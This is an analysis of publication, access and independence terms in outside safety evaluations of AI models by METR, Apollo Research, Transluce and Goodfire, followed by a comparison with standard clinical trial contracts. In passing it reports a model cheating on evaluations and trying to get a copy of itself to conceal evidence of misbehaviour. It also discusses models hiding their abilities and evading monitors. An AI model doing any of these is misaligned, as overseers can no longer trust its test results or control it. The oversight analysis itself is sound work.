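The most important item is probably the checklist of questions that only the developer can answer, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide its abilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, so the answers were part of the evidence for METR's conclusions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances and said that it had not independently verified them. The exact wording of such assurances matters, because "we know of no evidence that the model hides its abilities" is a much weaker statement than "we looked for such evidence and found none". Even if METR is right that the redactions left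 its conclusions unchanged, they gave readers less evidence for judging those conclusions.

In another example, from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR used a deliberately pessimistic method to project how capable OpenAI's models might become by April 2026. The projected time horizon was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR then adopted 20 hours as a conservative upper limit. METR says that confidential information from OpenAI made it more confident in this limit, but readers cannot verify this.

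There is also good evidence that OpenAI did not simply remove anything embarrassing from METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The cheating was frequent enough to make the time horizon measurement unreliable: the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR also reported that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI could presumably have kept these attempts out of the report, since METR learned of them from OpenAI.

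In the one case with full dates, the developer took at most five days to review and approve the report. METR first received access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November.

### Whether an unused veto matters

METR defends the arrangement because developers can share more technical detail if they know it will go no further, and because it is reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. METR also argues that informal evaluations let both sides try out methods without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship. The November timetable supports this, since METR had ten days between first access and its preliminary report, and a long negotiation over publication rights could have used them all.

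The argument from friction weakens as the arrangement becomes routine. In November 2025 METR called "this pilot" an excellent step forward, and the same sentence appears in the June 2026 report with "this pilot" changed to "this evaluation". By then METR and OpenAI had worked under similar terms for at least ten months, surely long enough to write their informal understanding into the contract. They would have needed only a sentence or two allowing OpenAI to remove confidential details but not to block conclusions. An informal understanding is also least dependable when a finding could prevent a launch, which is when the public most needs the evaluator to be free to speak. Some agreements from autumn 2026 do not include an approval right.

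OpenAI's approval right could also affect a report's content even if OpenAI never blocks a word. An evaluator who knows that the developer has to approve the report may soften a harsh sentence before sending the draft, because an argument could delay publication or lose the organisation its next invitation. The developer then receives a draft it can accept and asks for no changes. METR's statement that it did not change its conclusions after review would be true in this case too, so it is only weak evidence that the approval right had no effect.

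Nothing suggests that METR softened its reports in this way, and the findings on cheating are evidence against it. METR described the discovery of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour as reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch something worse. It gave sensible reasons, including OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of the model, and warned that a better-behaved future model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR would quite possibly have written the same thing without the approval right. But readers cannot check this, so the right makes a favourable judgement less convincing even if it did not influence METR.

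Removing the developer's approval right would solve only part of this problem because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, an evaluator may still believe that its future access depends on favourable findings. But it could at least publish a finding it considered serious enough to justify damaging the relationship, whereas an evaluator that needs approval could damage the relationship and still be unable to publish.

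Evaluators can partly protect themselves by refusing bad terms. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo does not accept work that would misrepresent its results. Such a policy helps most before the evaluator signs a contract. If a developer demands misleading cuts after testing, the evaluator can withhold its name from the report, but it remains bound by confidentiality and the public learns nothing.

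Self-censorship would be hard to measure. An evaluator could give its draft to a trusted third party before the developer sees it, which would reveal any later changes but not what its staff chose to leave out of the draft. Comparing reports written with and without an approval right would be more informative. METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but it lacked the kind of private information it had about OpenAI's models, so a difference in tone could reflect a difference in evidence. A fairer comparison would need the same evaluator, the same developer and similar access under both kinds of contract.

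### Why secret terms are hard to compare

Confidential terms put the evaluator at a disadvantage in negotiations. The developer knows what each of its evaluators has accepted, but an evaluator that receives an approval clause cannot easily find out whether another evaluator negotiated it down to a right to redact. The other evaluator may breach its own contract by answering. METR, for example, described its NDA as "standard", which could mean standard for OpenAI, for METR or for the whole industry. Outsiders cannot compare the documents to find out which.

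Evaluators' own precautions make it even harder to compare contracts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, so casual conversations between organisations are unlikely to reveal much about contracts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that existing contracts are bespoke and that even regulators rarely see their terms, so anyone drafting a template agreement has little information about current practice. Some developers' reports do not name the outside evaluators. The paper argues that standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable auditor. At present, a developer could choose the evaluator that accepted the most restrictive terms, and nobody else would be able to tell.

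Industry guidance has so far concentrated on matters other than who decides whether an evaluation report gets published. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists sound methods, expertise, appropriate access and security among the key elements of an outside assessment. It expects assessors to keep confidentiality agreements, but does not list a right to publish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports explain what claim the evaluators tested, how much computing power they used and how they checked for cheating, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Following this advice would improve the reports that are published.

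AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends as a baseline for drafting agreements, addresses the problem more directly. It covers disclosure of who the evaluator is, what it examined, and what limits applied to its access and publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that watchdogs check whether assessments meet the standard. Readers could then tell an approval right from a redaction right without seeing the contract. They would also have a better chance of working out who was responsible for a gap in a report, since evaluators sometimes make their own cuts. Apollo Research, for instance, starts each project at its highest level of secrecy and redacts sensitive information from its publications itself.

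Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some parts of a contract private, such as prices and the security measures that protect a model. A developer can publish the publication clause without revealing either, as OpenAI did.

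## What changed in the embedded-evaluator agreements of autumn 2026?

The contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI reached with embedded evaluators in autumn 2026 do not include this requirement. The companies can still remove confidential information, but METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have the right to tell readers when a removal affects their conclusions. The evaluators can also see training runs, monitoring records and unreleased models, though the extent of their access differs greatly between the two companies and among OpenAI's evaluators.

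### METR's terms at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluation in a September essay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wants every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models.

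Six METR employees now have employee-like access at Anthropic. The company gave them its own equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report, that METR's team can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This is a sensible standard because METR's main job is to check the risk team's conclusions, although some engineers may well see things that the risk team does not.

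Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it kept a right to require redactions, which it described as narrow. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company would be unable to silence its evaluators. That is true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can still require METR to redact evidence.

Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. Part of this difference may be reasonable. SecureBio studies biological risk, where a full report could help an attacker, and a biologist testing a model has little need to read the engineers' internal discussions. The reason is less obvious for Accenture, a general consultancy. A statement that independent evaluators reviewed an Anthropic model can now mean quite different things, depending on the evaluators.

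### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a separate subject and set of materials. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Agreement | Work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, by a team of six | Employee-like use of internal tools and systems | Anthropic may redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer; six staff for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
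| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitoring planned as well | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
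| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI explained the reasoning behind this division in September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. According to Constantin, the document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that is relevant to its safety and can be tested with evidence. A safety case uses such claims to argue that the company is managing a risk adequately. OpenAI expects several evaluators to examine different parts of a safety case, depending on their expertise.

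Apollo's assignment follows this plan closely. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that it will assess:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developer's intentions;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Limited access affects some of these claims more than others. A single clear transcript could disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but proving it would take much more evidence. Suppose a model makes such an attempt in one of every 100,000 internal sessions. An evaluator who read 20,000 randomly chosen sessions and recognised every attempt would have about an 82% chance of finding none. If the developer chose the sessions, a clean result would be even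 weaker evidence. OpenAI's description of what Apollo will receive covers only the first stage of Apollo's work, which concerns training, so the access that matters most for this claim may still be open to negotiation.

METR has more freedom within its assignment. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR will set its own priorities within it, decide which searches and experiments to try, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This arrangement is good for finding unexpected problems, since an evaluator who notices something odd can investigate it without renegotiating the project. The findings will be less informative about OpenAI's other training runs.

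The Transluce pilot examines the tests themselves. Transluce's staff can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and can run some of their own tools on the models. They will have access to at least one internal-only model. Transluce has editorial control over its report but is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. If a test caught nine in ten deceptive answers from a released model but four in ten from an internal one, Transluce could publish only the first figure, and readers would overestimate the test. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone outside OpenAI's management should see both figures.

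Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but a company that recently discussed selling itself to a developer should not be the only outsider checking that developer's models. Goodfire is not the only outsider in this case, and OpenAI may benefit from its help whether or not anyone counts it as oversight.

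OpenAI also has general protocols for embedded assessments. They cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict people from moving between an evaluator and the company it examines. These restrictions matter in such a small field because an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy it now. The protocols also provide for responsible disclosure, a computer security practice in which whoever finds a flaw gives the owner time to fix it before publishing. This delay is easier to defend for a flaw that outsiders could exploit than for a finding about how a model behaves inside the company, since publishing such a finding early would embarrass the developer without helping an attacker.

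### Conversations with OpenAI's employees

The most contested terms concern whom the evaluators may talk to. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. According to NPR, if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI would therefore find out if an employee it had not approved tried to raise a safety concern with Apollo.

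Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from an employee in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, if it has them, or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the evaluation's conclusions, but presumably it could not repeat what the engineer said.

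The attestation rule helps prevent errors, since engineers misremember things and a remark about one team's system may be wrong about another's. But OpenAI could have protected accuracy with less control over what Apollo publishes, for instance by letting it publish the remark as unconfirmed alongside the company's reply. The actual rule also protects confidentiality, and it puts the burden on Apollo to find another source.

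Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. This seems right, and especially important for a short pilot, because a newcomer with six weeks and thousands of transcripts needs somebody to tell them which ones are strange.

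OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learned informally. It expects the relationships to deepen over time. Ahmad described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Ahmad and Von Arx could both be right, because OpenAI may have shared very sensitive materials about a few subjects while keeping the evaluators away from everything else.

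### What an evaluator may say about its own limits

Meta-transparency, the evaluator's right to describe the limits it worked under, partly makes up for these restrictions. The evaluators negotiated slightly different versions of it.

METR may disclose whether Anthropic used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, and it will list the questions it could not assess. Transluce can disclose whether OpenAI's redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, in addition to publishing its access requests that were refused. It will report its other working conditions under the AEF-1 disclosure standard.

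Apollo's and Transluce's versions matter most before anyone writes a report. An evaluator that never received the monitoring records has nothing to redact, so if it could disclose only redactions, readers would not learn that the records were missing. Transluce can publish refused requests, which shows readers what it wanted to examine and could not. This also slightly discourages OpenAI from refusing, because it has to consider how a refusal will look in print.

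All these rights depend on the evaluator honestly and clearly describing something it cannot show. This can be difficult even with good intentions, because a sentence such as "Anthropic removed a chart of how quickly its researchers finish a certain task with AI help" may reveal part of what the chart contained.

### The redactions in METR's November assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was a serious test of these rights. METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research and development. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

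Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

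This shows readers that the main conclusions are METR's own and rest heavily on evidence that outsiders have not seen. METR also vouches that it has mentioned every important gap, so its reputation would suffer if someone later found a significant omission. The table could help legislators and regulators decide what to demand if they ever have the power.

The reader still cannot check the estimate. This matters more here than it would if the hidden evidence were a simple count of failed tests. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Another equally honest evaluator with the same documents might have reached a noticeably different figure, and the public version doesn't contain enough evidence to show how different.

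A reader also cannot tell whether Anthropic removed too much. Information about how to speed up AI research is valuable to competitors and possibly dangerous for the world, so a company might redact much the same paragraphs whether its motive was purely commercial or purely concern for safety. METR had seen the redacted evidence when it wrote its published conclusions and was free to make them more alarming, so it would be a mistake to assume that the evidence was worse for Anthropic than those conclusions.

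The October announcement suggested that Anthropic had a limited redaction right, but METR's report describes a right to redact "any non-public information". The assessment may have followed separate terms, or Anthropic may have meant to use a broad right sparingly. Even under a right limited to secrets that would help competitors, Anthropic could have removed most of the evidence here, because the subject of the assessment was itself such a secret. Anthropic might have very little to redact under the same limit in a report on whether its models deceive their users.

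METR seems to have had to leave out more evidence in this case than in its 2025 report on GPT-5, when OpenAI could have blocked publication entirely but removed only a few details. METR had seen much more at Anthropic, so there was more to remove, and the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's veto was the better arrangement. Deeper access tends to improve an evaluator's judgement while leaving a larger share of the reasons for it secret.

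The lack of a veto appears to have helped METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, though it had to leave out most of its best evidence. On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, concluding that the company had understated the acceleration. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its own more powerful successors, and that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

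One remedy would be for a second outsider to see the complete evidence. METR played a similar role in 2025, when Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and obtained further non-public evidence through follow-up questions, so the public had the opinion of an outsider who knew what had been redacted. METR wrote the November assessment, so a different organisation would have to review that one. Transluce's agreement has a version of this check, since the board committee receives the unredacted findings, but the committee belongs to the organisation whose subsidiary Transluce is examining.

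Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, commented on the Anthropic agreement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would help because other researchers can rerun them on a released model without seeing any confidential documents. Those researchers could not have checked METR's whole estimate this way, since part of the question was how Anthropic's own staff work.

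### Is the access enough?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners and useful subjects when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment and looks like a retreat from it. Mowshowitz also says that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

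In September, seven weeks before it announced its own pilot, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model it runs. Apollo cited the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, a problem that arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch. An outsider who sees only selected parts of the company may miss such problems.

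The argument continued into December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Their warning is plausible for the broad claims about internal use and detection. Apollo seems more likely to reach a definitive finding on training incentives, because OpenAI has already listed the checkpoints, data and intervention records that Apollo will receive for that work.

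If Apollo had refused, it would have upheld its standard, but the public would have learned nothing from it about OpenAI's training. By accepting, Apollo risks lending its name to a reassuring report based on incomplete access. Its meta-transparency rights reduce this risk if readers pay as much attention to the list of unanswered questions as to the conclusions, which journalists and politicians may not do.

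The case for accepting also depends on whether the pilots lead to anything better. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Mowshowitz hopes the programme will be a step towards what Altman promised, though that will be hard to keep hoping for if the 2027 agreements look much like these.

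### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, too small, and there only by permission. Better access would not answer this more basic objection. Gyges made the argument in a mid-September essay, before Anthropic announced METR's terms.

Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic if it had to meet the rules for accountants, and suggests that an accounting firm publicly review METR's conflicts of interest. That would be sensible and inexpensive. METR deserves credit for its disclosure, but the disclosure doesn't specify whether the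 people assessing Anthropic have close friends there.

Gyges points out that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and that a large supply of tokens is worth a lot. This point is weaker for tokens that METR spends on testing Anthropic's model, which are a cost of the assessment and enrich nobody. It is stronger for METR's other research, because relying on free tokens for that work would give Anthropic some leverage over METR. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

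Gyges's weaker point is that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the donors always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof. If the grant was part of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August, it made up about a seventh of the total. METR could probably survive without it, which limits how much influence it could give the donors.

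Gyges also says METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people at Anthropic would be roughly a sixth of METR's staff, and METR has agreed to work at OpenAI as well. A team of six can investigate a few important questions in depth but can't monitor the whole company. The money raised in August will help only as fast as METR can find and train suitable people.

The hardest objection to answer is that embedded evaluators depend on the company's permission. Anthropic can end METR's access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them for being difficult. The October terms protect what METR may publish, but Gyges had already called publication rights insufficient without enforceable powers of oversight.

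Anthropic would face public questions if it expelled METR. This gives METR some protection, especially while the arrangement is new and well known, but a less famous evaluator would have much less. The protection also does nothing to make Anthropic act on a finding. Even with perfect access and complete freedom to publish, METR could only tell the public that a training run was dangerous, and somebody else would have to stop it.

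METR's November findings count against Gyges's claim that METR is too compromised to be useful. Despite its social ties, METR reported that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's work. The findings are weaker evidence of how METR would act if a conclusion threatened Anthropic's business or METR's own access. Anthropic's discussions with other evaluators therefore matter, because several evaluators with different funders and friends would be harder to influence than one, as long as the new ones also got strong rights to publish.

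### Which terms could already form a template?

The agreements have similar publication terms. The evaluator writes the report, the developer can remove confidential information, and the evaluator may disclose that the removals affected its conclusions. METR agreed to these terms with Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce agreed to similar ones with OpenAI, which suggests that both companies consider such terms possible. A template agreement could include them now. It could also require evaluators to report their working conditions under AEF-1, as Transluce has promised to do, so that readers could compare assessments.

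Anthropic and OpenAI also both provide equipment and a place to work, and METR and Transluce both take no fee, though they accept free use of the models. A template would probably have to allow for paid evaluators too, since few commercial firms could work without a fee.

The agreements differ more on what the developer may remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This exclusion is short and easy to copy, and it closes a possible loophole, because a damaging finding based on internal documents is arguably non-public until someone publishes it. METR was still able to state its main conclusions, but a future evaluator would be safer with Apollo's wording.

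The parties had to choose other terms for each project: the models, the training run, the documents, the length of the visit and the employees whom the evaluators could meet. A standard contract could not fill in these details, but it could provide a form for listing them and a procedure for requesting more. OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models, by contrast, is a general policy choice that would apply just as easily to other evaluators. A template that adopted it would keep the public from reading evaluators' results on the models that outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine.

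The largest gap is in how disputes are resolved. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it can go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it can go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, so this is better than an appeal to the person who made the original decision. But the committee is still part of the OpenAI Foundation, and Transluce's published terms do not provide for an arbitrator chosen by both sides.

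## Did standard contracts shorten the start of clinical trials?

Standard contracts probably shortened the negotiation of legal terms in clinical trials by several weeks. The evidence that they let hospitals enrol patients sooner is much weaker, because a trial also needs a budget, ethics approval and signatures, and any of these can take longer than the contract. Most measurements come from American university hospitals, and the usual baseline is a study of contracts from 2010.

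### What 29 research centres timed in 2010

Kiriakis, Gaich and colleagues (2013), in *Observational study of contracts processing at 29 CTSA sites*, measured contracting times using the same definitions at every centre. The centres all held Clinical and Translational Science Awards (CTSAs), federal grants that support medical research at universities and hospitals. The two sides took an average of 55 days to agree the terms of a clinical trial contract and 103 days to reach full execution, when everyone has signed.

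The medians were lower, at 39 and 91 days, so some very slow contracts must have raised the averages. The median time to agree terms ranged from 3 days at the fastest centre to 116 days at the slowest, a far wider gap than the study found between contracts with and without a master agreement.

Parties using a master agreement agreed on terms 33 days sooner on average. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Initiative speeds clinical trials contract negotiations* (2015) reports that this could cut the time from 55 days to 22. The usual figures for the longer interval are 103 days and 73, from *Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement (ACTA)*, a background page by the University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP).

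A master agreement appears to have saved about a month of negotiating terms, but no time after the terms were agreed. On average, 48 days passed between agreeing the terms and signing the contract (103 minus 55), compared with 51 days under a master agreement (73 minus 22). Budget talks, ethics approval and collecting signatures probably filled much of that time. UIDP calls the whole 103 days "negotiation time", which makes it look as though better contract wording could save all of it.

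Even the 30-day improvement in signing is uncertain, because Kiriakis and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of master agreements on the time until a contract was fully signed. They did find a significant effect for previously negotiated terms, meaning wording that both sides had accepted before and agreed to use again. Such terms brought forward both the agreement and the signing by 22 days. Oddly, the more formal arrangement had the less certain effect on signing, which may be due to chance. But the result suggests that a hospital and a company can get much of the benefit by starting from their last contract, which takes almost no preparation.

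### Master agreements suit regular partners

*Collaboration in Action* (Tran, Bowman-Carpio and colleagues, 2017) examined 581 new contracts for company-sponsored trials at the University of California's five medical campuses from July 2013 to December 2014. The university's central office had negotiated master agreements with more than 30 companies, and these covered 38% of the contracts. Agreeing the terms took 39 days on average with a master agreement and 73 days without one. The 34-day difference is nearly identical to the one in the 2010 study.

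Master agreements may not account for all of those 34 days, because companies that had one averaged six contracts with the university during the study, while the others averaged two. Lawyers who deal with each other every few months know which clauses the other side will refuse, so they would probably have been faster even without a master agreement. Speed also varied between campuses. One sent its first comments on a draft after 6 days and another after 33, though Tran and colleagues note that some contracting offices had other duties, such as preparing budgets.

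The same study also found that in 86% of the contracts, the two sides had agreed the legal terms by the time the university finished the other steps, which included ethics approval, conflict-of-interest checks and the budget. Agreeing the terms a month earlier would probably not have let most of these trials enrol patients any sooner.

A master agreement can also take years to negotiate, because its terms have to suit every trial that might later fall under it, according to *Master Template Agreements*, guidance from the University of Oklahoma's health sciences centre (OUHSC). The agreement then typically lasts three to five years and is very hard to amend. A company that signs six contracts every eighteen months would use a four-year agreement about 16 times, while one that signs two would use it about five times. Stanford Medicine's *Contract Negotiation* lists more than 100 master agreements,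 but few institutions do that much business with that many companies.

There is also a little evidence on confidentiality agreements, which come first in both clinical trials and AI evaluations. The University of Kansas Cancer Center and Covance, a firm that companies hire to run their trials, negotiated a master agreement with a one-page form for each new study. Mackay and King followed 22 studies over a year in *How Does a Master CDA Affect Timelines?* The drug companies behind the studies accepted the master agreement for only eight of them. Those eight agreements took 24 business days on average, and the other 14 took 29.

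A saving of five days is small, and the master agreement looks even less important when the other 14 studies are broken down. Four of them came from one company that insisted on its own standard text, which the cancer centre had signed before. Without those four, the average rises to 35 days, so the four must have averaged only about 14. In this very small sample, contracts took less time with one side's familiar text than under a master agreement. Even a one-page form took nearly five weeks, which is surprising because it can't have left much to negotiate.

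### How lawyers wrote a contract for everyone

The Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement (ACTA) was meant to give similar savings to parties without a master agreement. Contract experts from 25 academic institutions wrote it with UIDP and took advice from drug companies. *Quantitative assessment of the impact of standard agreement templates* (Lawrence, Bruce and colleagues, 2023) describes how they wrote it.

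The experts listed 28 terms that appear in trial contracts and ranked them from easiest to hardest to negotiate. Eight caused the most trouble:

- insurance;
- confidential information;
- publication;
- limits on liability;
- injuries to participants;
- use and ownership of data;
- intellectual property;
- indemnification, which settles who pays if someone else sues.

For the hardest terms, the group wrote down the position hospitals usually preferred and the one companies usually preferred. It then used the wording that earlier negotiations had settled on where it could, since two lawyers might otherwise exchange drafts for weeks before reaching the same compromise. Some terms needed more discussion because the parties faced different risks or local laws, and the group settled for language that met most of their concerns. Lawrence and colleagues describe the result as "acceptable, if not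 completely satisfactory, to all parties". UIDP also offers an annotated version that explains the wording, which should help lawyers who took no part in writing it.

The group tested the draft for serious flaws in five studies from five companies, at about 40 sites. It made no substantive changes and published the agreement in October 2014, about two years after the initiative began. A companion confidentiality agreement follows the same approach.

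The involvement of both sides probably mattered a good deal. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) describes a small company that brought its own template to four American children's hospitals. None accepted it outright, and each wanted its own language. At two of the hospitals, the company used the hospital's template instead, to avoid further redrafting and legal fees. Contract negotiations took 41 weeks on average. Four hospitals are too few for a general estimate, and the trial had other problems, such as a dispute at one hospital over who would own the patient data. Still, the company's standard contract saved no obvious time, because the hospitals had not agreed to it.

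More than 350 organisations have accepted the ACTA's terms, but this does not oblige them to use the agreement in any particular trial. Stanford reports that many companies still prefer their own contracts. CTTI, a partnership of public bodies and companies that studies how to improve trials, found that contract language still varies considerably and that contracts and budgets contribute significantly to delays.

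### The savings that users reported

Lawrence and colleagues surveyed users of the ACTA twice. In the first survey, which covered 2015 to 2017, 55 organisations reported about 90 uses and an average saving of 40 days, with estimates ranging from seven days to six months. In 2021 the researchers asked 13 sites that had helped write the agreement about their contracts from 2019 to 2021. Seven sent complete data, covering 122 uses, and saved an average of 55 days compared with negotiations that used no standard agreement.

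The 90 uses in the first survey amount to less than one per organisation per year. The five California campuses alone had signed 581 new contracts in eighteen months, so the ACTA could have covered only a small share of the trials at these institutions. The researchers did not collect the total number of contracts, so the exact share is unknown. The seven sites in the second survey used the ACTA much more, for about six contracts per site per year, but people who helped to write a contract are likely to be unusually keen on it and quick at using it.

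Both sides have to agree to use the ACTA, and they are more likely to do so when they expect few disputes. The way sites count contracts strengthens this selection, because if either side changes the text, the site must call the contract a modified ACTA. If a hospital and a company start from the ACTA but spend two months arguing over patents and then change the text, their contract does not count as a use of the ACTA. The average for the ACTA therefore leaves out some of the cases in which it failed to prevent a long negotiation.

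The second survey's result may reflect this selection. It found a saving of 55 days, which is as long as the average negotiation in the 2010 study. Contracts without a standard agreement must therefore have taken more than 55 days at these sites, perhaps because the easy ones had already moved to the ACTA.

Some sites also moved ACTA contracts to the front of the queue to encourage people to use the agreement. This would have sped up those contracts even if the wording had saved no time, and it may have delayed other trials. Sites also measured negotiation time differently. One reported negotiations of less than a day, while another included the time the company spent reviewing the contract.

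Two parties that accept a contract without changes skip the slowest part of the process, so they very likely save some time. But 40 or 55 days is the difference between contracts that used the ACTA and contracts that did not. A hospital that required the ACTA for all its contracts would probably save less time per contract on average.

Lawrence and colleagues cite the University of California study in support of their first survey, saying it found 39 days with "standard agreements" and 73 without. The California figures are for master agreements between the university and particular companies. The ACTA came out less than three months before that study stopped collecting data, and Tran and colleagues mention its effects as something they planned to explore. The California result shows that two partners save time by settling terms in advance, which is weaker support for a template that strangers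 can use.

The modified ACTA may be more realistic than the unmodified one. Parties who cannot accept the whole text negotiate only a few terms, most often in the section on inventions and patents. Mayo Clinic used a modified version 36 times between 2019 and 2021 and took 28 days on average. The University of Utah used one 30 times and took 58 days, slightly longer than the 2010 average for agreeing terms. Neither institution provided a comparison with its other contracts, so these figures do not show whether the modified version saved time. Utah's figure does suggest that a template open to some negotiation can still take about two months to agree. Duke University's *Industry Clinical Trial Agreement (CTA) process summary* tells its contract staff to try a master agreement, previously agreed language or a modified ACTA, and does not mention the unmodified one.

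### A federal template and the pandemic trials

The ACTA covers trials that companies pay for. In 2015 and 2016, many of the same institutions wrote a second template, the Federal Demonstration Partnership Clinical Trial Subaward Agreement, for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. A coordinating university uses the agreement to pass federal money and duties on to the hospitals that enrol patients. Almost all the centres with federal research awards registered to use a version of it.

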